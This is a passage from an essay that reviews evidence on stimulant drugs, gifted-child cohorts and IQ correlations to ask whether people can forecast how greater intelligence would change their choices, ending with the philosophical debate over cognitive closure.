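| All tasks together | 0.12† | 0.21† | 0.21 |

The daggers mark statistically significant effects, which chance alone would rarely produce. The two largest figures for amphetamine have no dagger because they come from two or three studies that disagreed widely. The plausible range for amphetamine's effect on ignoring distractions runs from a very large harm (−1.15) to an enormous benefit (3.11).

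Overall, modafinil's effect was equivalent to about 2 IQ points and methylphenidate's to about 3. A gain of 3 points would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. The largest significant effect, methylphenidate's on recall, converts to about 6 points, but the conversion only changes the unit, so remembering a few more words from a list does not mean someone has become 6 points more intelligent.

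The true effects may be smaller. Roberts and colleagues could not get the data they needed from 22 papers, many of which had reported no benefit. An earlier analysis of 48 studies, *Prescription Stimulants' Effects on Healthy Inhibitory Control, Working Memory, and Episodic Memory* (2015), found that methylphenidate and amphetamine helped people remember things after a delay, but it also found signs that disappointing results had gone unpublished. *The Efficacy of Modafinil as a Cognitive Enhancer* (2019) put modafinil's overall effect at 0.10, or 1.5 points, and found that 200 mg worked no better than 100 mg.

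Caffeine may work about as well as prescription stimulants on some tasks. *Cognitive enhancement effects of stimulants* reports a small trial with male participants in which caffeine improved sustained attention and methylphenidate improved memory for material learned a day earlier. Modafinil had no significant effects.

### Working harder at a packing problem

Many of these tests ask people to do something simple, such as repeating digits or pressing a key when a shape appears. Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, wanted a task closer to the hard problems of everyday life, so they used the knapsack problem. Each item has a weight and a value, and the aim is to pack the most valuable set without exceeding a weight limit.

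An obvious method is to start with the items that are worth most per kilogram. Suppose the limit is 10 kg and the items are a 6 kg camera worth £66 and two 5 kg radios worth £50 each. The camera is worth £11 per kilogram and the radios £10, so the camera goes in first. Neither radio then fits, and the bag is worth £66. Packing both radios instead gives £100. With 12 items, there are 4,096 possible selections (2¹²), far too many to try one by one in a few minutes.

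Bowman and colleagues recruited 40 healthy people aged 18 to 35, who each came to four sessions at least a week apart. At each session they took one of four treatments, in random order and without knowing which: 30 mg of methylphenidate, 15 mg of dextroamphetamine (a form of amphetamine), 200 mg of modafinil or a placebo. The drug doses are at the high end of what doctors prescribe. Ninety minutes later, participants started a set of tasks that included eight knapsack problems with 10 or 12 items. They tried each problem twice, with up to four minutes per attempt. The screen showed the running total of weight and value, so participants didn't have to add them up.

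Participants found the best solution in about half of their attempts, and the drugs did not significantly change that. But the bags they packed on the drugs were worth slightly less on average, even though they worked harder. On methylphenidate, they spent about 29 seconds longer on each attempt and moved items in or out of the bag about 6 more times. On dextroamphetamine, they spent about 19 seconds longer and made about 7 more moves. The increases on modafinil were smaller and could have been due to chance.

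The researchers measured the quality of this effort by the average value that each move added to the bag. This average fell on all three drugs, by about as much as if the problems had become considerably harder. Part of this fall is arithmetic, because extra moves lower the average even when the final bag is worth the same. A person who packs a £100 bag in 20 moves gains £5 per move. If they then make 5 more moves and end up with the same bag, they gain £4 per move.

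The first full bag that participants packed also shared fewer items with the best solution when they were on a drug. Extra shuffling cannot explain this, because it happened after that bag was packed. Bowman and colleagues conclude that the drugs made people's choices more random. However, they did not set out hypotheses in advance, and the fall in value was small, so another team should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on it.

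The drugs seem to have made people more willing to work on the problems but no better at solving them. The definition of intelligence used here leaves out determination, so this effect does not count as a gain in intelligence.

### Feeling sharper

People who take these drugs may still believe they are thinking better. Ilieva, Boland and Farah (2012), in *Objective and subjective cognitive enhancing effects of mixed amphetamine salts*, tested this with 46 healthy people in their twenties, who took 20 mg of the mixture sold as Adderall in some sessions and a placebo in others. The participants completed tests of memory, self-control, creativity and reasoning, and practice questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test.

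The drug made no significant difference across 13 measures. On a 12-question test of abstract reasoning, for example, participants averaged 8.1 correct answers with the drug and 8.2 with the placebo.

After all the tests except the SAT questions, participants rated how the capsule had affected their performance on a scale from 1 to 100, where 50 meant no effect and 75 meant that it had somewhat improved. The average rating was 55 for the drug and 50 for the placebo, a small difference that was only just statistically significant. People who felt more improvement had not improved more, as the correlation between the felt and measured effects was practically zero (−0.06).

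The spread of the ratings suggests one possible reason. Placebo ratings clustered around 50, with a standard deviation of 4, while drug ratings had a standard deviation of 15. So people seem to have felt something on the drug and little or nothing on the placebo. Anyone who could tell that they had taken a stimulant might also have expected it to help. According to *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement*, journalists have called such drugs "brain steroids", a name that would lead most people to expect an effect.

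Doctors and psychologists noticed similar errors much earlier. Ilieva and colleagues quote a 1947 British report that servicemen on amphetamine usually judged its effects more favourably than the experimenter did. In a 1964 study by Smith and Beecher, people overestimated how well they had done on a calculus test whether or not they had taken amphetamine, but they overestimated by more on the drug. In 2004 Baranski and colleagues reported a similar pattern for modafinil, but only as a trend. An earlier study by Baranski and Pigeau, of people kept awake, did not find this pattern with amphetamine.

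All of these people had an advantage over anyone predicting how they would act if they were far more intelligent, because they were in the altered state and had just taken the tests. If they still could not tell whether their thinking had improved, we should be cautious about what people say about a state they have never been in.

But small changes are harder to judge than large ones. Someone whose bathroom scale is wrong by 2 kg can't use it to check whether they lost 1 kg last week, but can use it to confirm that they have lost 20 kg. Someone who gained 50 IQ points would probably notice, if only because books they had once given up on would now make sense. Stimulants also make people more energetic and cheerful, which may be what distorts their judgement, and a gain in intelligence need not have that effect. The trials therefore don't show that people would misjudge a large gain once they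 had it.

These trials cast more doubt on forecasts by people who treat their good days, when names come easily and work goes well, as a rough guide to what greater intelligence would be like. If people can't distinguish clearer thinking from greater energy in a laboratory, they probably can't do so on a good day either. Someone who says "I would finish my novel if I were smarter" may be remembering a week when they slept well.

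### What people choose on the drugs

A test score measures how well people can do something, but self-predictions are about what they would choose. A few experiments have measured choices, and *Enhancement stimulants* (Ilieva and Farah, 2013) describes several of them.

In one trial, Wardle and colleagues offered people a series of choices between an easy task for a little money and a harder task for more. The easy task was to press a button repeatedly with the index finger, and the harder one was to press it for longer with the little finger. The chance of being paid varied from one choice to the next. People chose the harder task more often on amphetamine than on a placebo.

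In another study, people who had tried both amphetamine and a sedative chose amphetamine before a task that required attention, but not before relaxing. Participants in a third study rated a mathematical task as more interesting after taking methylphenidate. So a drug can change what people are willing to work for, and even what interests them, within a couple of hours.

These changes seem to have little to do with better reasoning. Pressing a button with one's little finger is tiring, but greater intelligence doesn't make the right choice easier to see. Ilieva and Farah also surveyed 40 students who had taken stimulants without a prescription to help them work. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant no effect, the students rated the drugs' effect at 6.3 for attention and about 6.2 for both energy and motivation, but only 5.0 for intelligence. In a separate set of interviews, one student said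 that Adderall "doesn't necessarily make you smarter" and that its main benefit was no longer minding the work.

Ruth might respond in the same way. If she took amphetamine and spent the weekend reading medical journals, it would be safer to conclude that a more energetic version of her would go into research than that a more intelligent one would. To learn how intelligence affects choices, researchers would have to separate its effects from those of motivation, perhaps by comparing the drug with something that raised people's motivation without changing their test scores, such as a bonus payment.

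Choices made in one afternoon are also weak evidence of a person's lasting aims, because someone who works harder for £4 that day may have the same opinion of money as before.

### What schooling does

Education raises test scores more slowly than a drug does, but the gains last much longer. In a 2018 meta-analysis of more than 600,000 people, Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob estimated that each additional year of education raises scores by 1 to 5 IQ points, with an average of about 3.4.

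People who stay in school longer tend to have had higher scores to begin with, so the meta-analysis relied on three kinds of study that deal with this problem. Some compared people who had scored equally well as children but later had different amounts of schooling. Others compared people just before and after a law raised the school-leaving age. The rest, which gave the largest estimates, compared children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school.

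An extra year of school therefore raises test scores about as much as a dose of methylphenidate does for an afternoon. If the yearly gains added up, four more years would raise scores by about 14 points, but they may not. Researchers also disagree about whether schooling improves reasoning in general or mainly the skills that tests measure.

Researchers could in principle use schooling to test whether people foresee how such a gain will change them. Before a new law kept pupils at school for another year, researchers could ask them what jobs they expected to want at 25, then ask them at 25 what jobs they wanted. But the extra year also gives pupils knowledge, qualifications and new friends, and delays their first wages. If a boy who had expected to become a fisherman wanted to be an engineer by 25, researchers could not tell how much of the change came from the 3-point gain.

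### A direct test

A drug trial avoids most of these complications because only the capsule differs between the two sessions. Neither Ilieva and colleagues nor Bowman and colleagues asked people beforehand how they would choose on the drug, but that question would be easy to add to such a trial.

Participants would first predict the same choices twice, for a session on the drug and for an ordinary session. They might predict how many times out of 20 they would pick a harder task for more pay, how much of their fee they would give to charity, and whether they would take £20 now or £30 in a month. They would then make those choices for real, once on the drug and once on a placebo, without being told which they had taken. At the end they would guess which session had involved the drug, so researchers could check whether people who recognised it had behaved differently.

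The forecast for an ordinary session matters because people misjudge themselves even without a drug. Suppose a woman predicts she will pick the harder task 14 times on the drug and 12 times without it, but she picks it 11 times on the drug and 10 times without it. Her forecast for the drug session was 3 too high, but her forecast for the ordinary session was also 2 too high. She expected the drug to add 2 picks and it added 1, so she misjudged its effect by only 1.

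How many people would such a trial need? Researchers usually want an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect that is really there, and no more than a 5 per cent chance of reporting one that isn't. To detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between a group on the drug and a group on the placebo, they would need:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.2² = 392

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal-curve values for a 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent power. The trial would therefore need about 390 people in each group, or nearly 800 in all.

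It would need fewer if everyone took both capsules, because researchers could then compare each person with themselves and ignore the differences between people. The saving depends on how consistent people are from one session to the next. If the correlation between their two sessions is r, the number needed is:

people in total = 2 × (1 − r) × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.2²

Roberts and colleagues assumed a correlation of 0.70 when a study did not report one. With that figure, the trial would need about 118 people. With a correlation of 0.50, it would need 196. (On the first assumption, a study with 46 people, such as Ilieva and colleagues', has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gain of about 5 points but would often miss a gain of 3.)

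People who take both capsules, however, might remember their first choices and repeat them to be consistent, which would hide any effect of the drug. They might also try to make their forecasts come true. Asking only half of them to forecast would check for this, but it would require more people.

The effect on choices could easily be smaller than the effect on scores. If it were 0.1 standard deviations, the trial would need four times as many people, or about 470, even if everyone took both capsules and results from the two sessions had a correlation of 0.70.

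These numbers concern average choices. Researchers would also want to know whether the people who expected the drug to change them most did change most. Detecting a correlation of 0.2 between predicted and actual changes would take about 194 people. The correlation would also be hard to interpret if each person took each capsule only once, since a person's choices might differ between the two days for reasons unrelated to the drug. Several sessions on each capsule would help, but the trial would take more weeks and more people would drop out.

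Even a perfect version of this trial would test only a gain of a few points that lasts an afternoon. It could not show how people would act with 30 or 50 more points, or whether they would leave their jobs. Because the drug changes so little, anyone who predicted that they would choose exactly as usual would probably be nearly right. A high score might therefore show only that a person expected no change, and that person could be badly wrong about a larger gain.

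## What very able people can and cannot show

No drug adds 30 points to anyone's score, but about 2 per cent of people already score at least 30 points above the average. Ruth could find out how they live and use that as a first guess about how she would live if she scored as high. But most of them have been quick since childhood, and they may differ from Ruth in their parents, schooling and friends as well as in their scores.

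### Following gifted children to the age of 50

The psychologist Julian Stanley launched the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth in 1971. According to Vanderbilt University's *What can a 50-year study teach us about giftedness* (2022), the project has since tracked more than 5,000 people. Most joined at about 12 or 13, after taking the SAT several years early. A test written for their age would have been too easy to tell them apart. *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* calls the extra room at the top of a harder test "headroom".

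The most selective group scored at least 700 on the mathematical part or 630 on the verbal part before they were 13, which about 1 child in 10,000 can do. For comparison, the researchers also recruited 525 doctoral students from leading American science programmes, whose measured ability was closer to the top 1 in 200. They surveyed each group at about age 50. The posts they counted as high-impact included permanent professorships at major research universities, top jobs at very large companies and senior positions in government.

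| Group | High-impact post (% of men / women) | Family makes life worth living (% of men / women) | Work makes life worth living (% of men / women) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 | 13 / 7 | 60 / 69 | 12 / 14 |
| Top 1 in 200 | 15 / 12 | 60 / 66 | 20 / 18 |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | 20 / 20 | 68 / 75 | 18 / 25 |
| Doctoral students | 20 / 18 | 65 / 74 | 21 / 23 |

The last two columns come from an open question about what made people's lives worth living. In every group, far more people mentioned their family than their work. The people at 1 in 10,000 do not seem to have replaced ordinary attachments with grander ones. Nobody asked a matching group of average people, so the answers cannot show what high ability changes.

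They also differed a lot from one another. In the most selective group, about a quarter of the women and fewer than a tenth of the men were unwilling to work 40 hours a week, even in their ideal job. Men on average cared more about earning a high income and being the best in their field, and women more about having time for family and friends. The same average differences appear in the general population. Knowing only that someone had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 would tell you little about how they wanted to spend the week.

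The most selective group in the record offers a rough comparison for people who predict "I would cure diseases". By about age 50, some 3 per cent of the group had won a grant from the National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of medical research in the United States, and about 10 per cent had published research on living things. The share who worked against disease was probably higher, because many doctors and company scientists do neither, and someone who already cares about disease may be more likely than others in the group to work on it. Still, the prediction is far from certain, because most of the hundreds of people whose exceptional ability made such work possible did something else.

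Ability still mattered within the group. Lubinski and Benbow (2021), in *Intellectual Precocity*, report that more than a third of the range of ability lies within the top 1 per cent. When they divided over 2,300 of these people into quarters by their scores at 13, the top quarter was more likely than the bottom quarter to earn a doctorate, register a patent or have a very high income 25 years later. They found no point above which extra ability stopped helping. But the doctoral students held high-impact posts about as often as the far higher scorers, so their interests, training and determination seem to have made up for a large gap in ability.

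The kind of ability also affected what people did. Lubinski and Benbow describe 563 people who took tests of mathematical, verbal and spatial ability as teenagers. By age 48, 160 of them had published scholarly work or registered a patent. Those who wrote on literature or society tended to have stronger verbal than spatial ability, and those with patents tended to have the reverse. Together, the three abilities accounted for 18 per cent of the variation in which of four fields people had contributed to. So Ruth would need to know which of her abilities would grow, and even then most of the variation would be unexplained.

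*Life paths and accomplishments of mathematically precocious males and females* (2014) describes the two oldest groups, 1,650 people in all. Of these, 4.1 per cent had a permanent post at a major research university, 2.3 per cent were top executives at well-known companies and 2.4 per cent were lawyers at major firms. These rates are high by ordinary standards, but more than nine in ten of the group had none of these careers. People who picture their enhanced selves probably picture someone who has one.

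### Cooperation and patience

Careers depend on luck and opportunity, so researchers have also looked for links between test scores and simpler behavior. In 2019 the economists Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos reported experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, the same game of cooperation and betrayal that Epley and Dunning used. They gave people a test of abstract reasoning, grouped the higher and lower scorers separately and had each person play many rounds with the same partner before switching to a new one.

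At first both groups cooperated about equally often. Cooperation then rose among the higher scorers until it was nearly universal, and fell among the lower scorers. When the economists made each round with a partner more likely to be the last, players had less future cooperation to lose by betraying that partner, and the difference between the groups disappeared. So the higher scorers were not simply kinder, but seem to have been better at learning that cooperation benefited them and at sticking to a strategy that kept it going.

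This gives some support to the prediction "I would be more generous if I were smarter", but the person making it would have to specify with whom and for how long. The higher scorers were also playing one another, whereas an enhanced Ruth would spend most of her time among people who had not changed. Her new skill at long-term cooperation might need a partner who shared it.

Patience has been easier to study. Researchers offer people less money now or more later, and vary the sums and delays to see how much each person will give up to avoid waiting. In 2008 Noah Shamosh and Jeremy Gray combined 24 such studies and found a correlation of 0.23 between intelligence and willingness to wait.

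What would that imply for a large gain? Suppose an average person gains 3 standard deviations of intelligence, or 45 points. If we measure patience in standard deviations too, a straight line through the data gives:

expected patience = 0.23 × 3 ≈ 0.7 above average

spread around that figure = √(1 − 0.23²) ≈ 0.97

The first number is a substantial shift. The second is almost as large as the spread among people in general, which is 1, so people with the same test score differ in patience nearly as much as people in general do. If patience follows a normal curve, about 24 per cent of people at this very high score would still be less patient than the average person. "I would be more patient" is therefore a reasonable prediction, with odds of about three to one, but a forecast of any particular choice would be much less reliable.

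Ruth may be able to predict her patience better than a stranger could, because she already knows whether she is patient for someone with her score. Suppose she is 1 standard deviation less patient than average. If the gain added 0.7 and left the rest of her temperament alone, she would end up 0.3 below average, still less patient than most people. The spread of 0.97 would then describe how much people differ, not how unsure she should be about herself. But nobody knows whether the rest of her temperament would stay the same.

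The calculation also assumes that intelligence causes patience. Richer parents might give a child both a better education and enough savings to make waiting easy. If such things produced half of the correlation, raising Ruth's intelligence alone would move her patience by about 0.35. The calculation also assumes that patience rises in a straight line with intelligence, but it might level off once people can compare the two sums properly, since anyone who already waits whenever waiting pays would gain nothing from more patience. Finally, it assumes that the line continues beyond the people in the studies. A gain of 45 points would take someone from 100 to 145, which is among the rarest scores in those samples, or from 130 to 175, where there is no one to check the prediction against.

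### Forecasting one's own survival

In *IQ, Genes, and Miscalibrated Expectations* (2025), the economist Chris Dawson tested whether people with higher IQ scores forecast their own futures better. He used a survey in which 3,946 English adults over 50 estimated their chances of living to an age such as 75 or 85. They were interviewed up to nine times between 2002 and 2019.

Dawson compared people's predictions about their lifespan with official life tables, allowing for differences in health, lifestyle and inherited longevity (University of Bath, 2025, *New IQ research shows why smarter people make better decisions*). The errors of the lowest-scoring 2.5 per cent were more than twice as large as those of the highest-scoring 2.5 per cent. High scorers' answers also varied less between interviews. Dawson told Dolan that he had expected low scorers to be too optimistic, but they erred in both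 directions (Dolan, 2025, *People with higher intelligence make more accurate predictions about their lifespan*).

Dolan reports that errors shrank by nearly 20 per cent for each extra standard deviation of IQ, which is close to the estimates Dawson made using genes. Direct comparisons of test scores with errors give a figure closer to 10 per cent. The genetic method relies on children inheriting their parents' gene variants at random, so people with more of the variants linked to high scores should not differ systematically in other ways. It can mislead if the same variants also affect forecasts by another route, such as personality.

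The life tables show how long people usually live, and Dawson did not check how long his participants lived. So a woman who correctly sensed that she was frailer than her medical record suggested would have counted as mistaken. High scorers could do well by knowing the typical lifespan and predicting something close to it. Starting from what happens to people in general is still a useful skill, and the students who predicted they would buy daffodils lacked it.

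Dawson told Dolan that he saw no reason to expect a different result for younger people or other kinds of forecast, but that he had no evidence for this. If he is right, an enhanced Ruth would predict her own future better than she does now. But she has to make today's forecast with her present ability, and she has no life table for people who have gained 50 points.

### Why the top of the range says little

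Studies of behavior rely mostly on people of near-average intelligence because very intelligent people are rare. On a normal curve, about 1 person in 740 is more than 3 standard deviations above the mean (a score of 145), and about 1 in 31,600 is more than 4 above (160). A random sample the size of Dawson's would contain about five people above 145 and probably nobody above 160. Five people are too few to show whether the relationship between ability and forecasting stays linear, curves or ends above 145.

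Test makers who calibrate a test on 2,000 people can expect fewer than three of them to score above 145, so they have almost no data for deciding what performance deserves a score of 150 rather than 160. High scores are also partly luck. Suppose that 90 per cent of the variation in a test's scores reflects real differences and the rest is chance. People who score 160 would then score about 154 on average on a second test (100 + 0.9 × 60), because many more people have a true level near 150 and a good day than have a true level of 160.

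The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth avoids part of the problem by searching for rare people and giving them a harder test. Even so, Lubinski and Benbow note that some of the children reached the test's ceiling before they were 13. They estimate that nearly everyone in the 1-in-10,000 group had an IQ of 160 or more, although on the normal curve the cutoff for that group is about 156. A gap of a few points hardly matters for describing gifted children, but it shows how little definite meaning IQ scores have in this range.

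Counts of very able people are just as unreliable. In a discussion under *HIA and X-risk part 2*, one reader estimated that about 11 million people in the world have an IQ above 145. Another objected that this applied test norms from rich countries to everyone. Lowering the assumed world average IQ from 100 to 90 cuts the estimate to about 1 million. No one has tested a representative sample of the world's population, so choosing between these figures is partly guesswork.

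Being rare also affects how very able people live. A child who goes ten years without meeting anyone quicker than she is may become lonely or arrogant, or her teachers may leave her alone. Some of what we see in very able adults may therefore come from standing out rather than from ability itself. Those effects might vanish if everyone gained 45 IQ points at once.

### Proposals for strong enhancement

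Some people want to raise intelligence far beyond the range these studies cover. The methods they discuss include implants that connect a brain to a computer, added brain tissue, and changes to the genes of adults or embryos. For embryos, advocates estimate the possible gain with a calculation much like the one for patience. Existing genetic scores account for about 12 per cent of the variation in IQ, a correlation of about 0.35, which advocates round down to a third. By this calculation, if technicians could raise an embryo's genetic score by 10 standard deviations, its expected IQ would rise by 3.3 standard deviations, or about 50 points.

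That requires the line to stay straight for 10 standard deviations, far beyond any person who has lived. Some advocates hope to reach 7 standard deviations above the mean in intelligence itself. On a normal curve, about 1 person in 800 billion would be that intelligent, and far fewer than 800 billion people have ever been born.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen supports developing methods to increase human intelligence, and in *HIA and X-risk part 2* he tries to collect the reasons against doing so. He does not believe many of the objections as he states them, though some give him pause. One objection is that nobody understands the tails of cognitive performance, so we don't know what strongly enhanced people would be like. If they shared some unforeseen tendency, it could have large effects, and he adds that most large changes are bad.

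Another objection is that enhancement might make people more capable without making them wiser, like a three-year-old who suddenly gains an adult's strength. The child would do little harm if they also gained an adult's self-control, but the strength alone would be disastrous. Enhancement could easily be this lopsided, because developers would aim at what they can measure. As one reader pointed out, there are IQ tests but no accepted test of wisdom.

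He also suggests that the first people to choose enhancement might be unusually reckless or overconfident, and that being cleverer than everyone around them might make them more so. Even on a small scale, this would matter to forecasters, because early users would be the first real reference class for enhanced people, but a biased one. A cautious accountant could learn from their record only after allowing for the kind of person who volunteers first.

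The reply is that more able people could also have better judgement. Benson-Tilsen's broad definition of intelligence includes good judgement and wisdom, so a method that raised all of it would improve those too. Dawson's results give this reply some support, since higher scorers were less often badly wrong about the odds. In the study by Proto and his colleagues, higher scorers learned to resist a quick gain that would have led to a larger loss later. Neither result shows that very able people choose better aims.

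The reader who estimated that 11 million people score above 145 was more pessimistic, saying that almost none of them work on the danger from advanced AI, which the reader considers urgent. The reader concluded that strategic good sense either has little to do with intelligence or doesn't grow much with it. But those people may have considered the matter and disagreed, or wanted to do other things.

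The reader's method is a good one, whatever the right explanation is. Anyone who says "If I were smarter, I would do this" can check whether people smarter than them do it. If they mostly don't, the speaker has to explain why their own smarter self would be an exception. An existing aim can be a good explanation. For example, Ruth may care about hospital waiting lists far more than most gifted mathematicians do. But then her forecast depends on her keeping that aim, and depends less on the gain in intelligence than she thought.

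### A difference of degree or of kind

All of these comparisons depend on greater intelligence being more of something people already have. If a large enough gain brought a different kind of understanding, even a large number of records of very able people would be a poor guide to how people would act.

The philosopher Colin McGinn argued in 1989 that people may never be able to grasp some truths. He calls a mind cognitively closed to something if it can't form the concepts needed to understand it. Rats are closed to ideas that monkeys can grasp, and monkeys to ideas that people can, so it would be surprising if people were closed to nothing. His main example is how the brain produces consciousness. We can observe our experiences only through introspection and brains only through the senses, and the theories we build from what we sense only add more physical things. McGinn concludes that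 consciousness has an ordinary natural explanation that we can't reach.

Daniel Dennett objected that the comparison with animals fails. A monkey can't understand the answer to a question about electrons, but it can't understand the question either. People can ask how the brain produces consciousness, and language lets them frame new questions without any obvious limit. This weakens the analogy but doesn't refute McGinn, because people may be able to ask a question without being able to follow the answer.

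The physicist David Deutsch takes the opposite view in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*. He argues that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that can be understood. His case draws on the fact that any general-purpose computer can run any program that another can, given enough time and memory. If brains are computers, a more capable mind can differ from ours only in speed and memory, and people can extend both with notebooks and machines.

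Deutsch moves quickly from the claim that people can carry out a process to the claim that they can understand it. A patient clerk could work through a program's instructions on paper for years and have no idea what the program was doing. Deutsch could answer that understanding is itself a process, which the clerk could also learn to carry out. He may be right, but nobody knows how to teach that process, and learning it might make the clerk a very different thinker.

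"Enough time" may also be more than anyone has, as it would be for working out Deep Blue's moves on paper. Even if Deutsch is right about what people can understand in principle, an idea that took Ruth's enhanced self an hour might take her longer than she has to live. The dispute matters more to what could happen after the enhancement. If Deutsch is right, her enhanced self could in principle explain its choices to an unenhanced person, given patience on both sides, but if McGinn is right, it may have reasons that no explanation could get across.

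Difficult ideas have repeatedly turned out to be much harder to find than to follow. It took Newton and Leibniz to invent calculus, which ordinary 17-year-olds now learn at school. This pattern seems to favour Deutsch, but it cannot show whether some ideas are beyond everyone, because the historical record contains only ideas that a human brain produced and could therefore hold.
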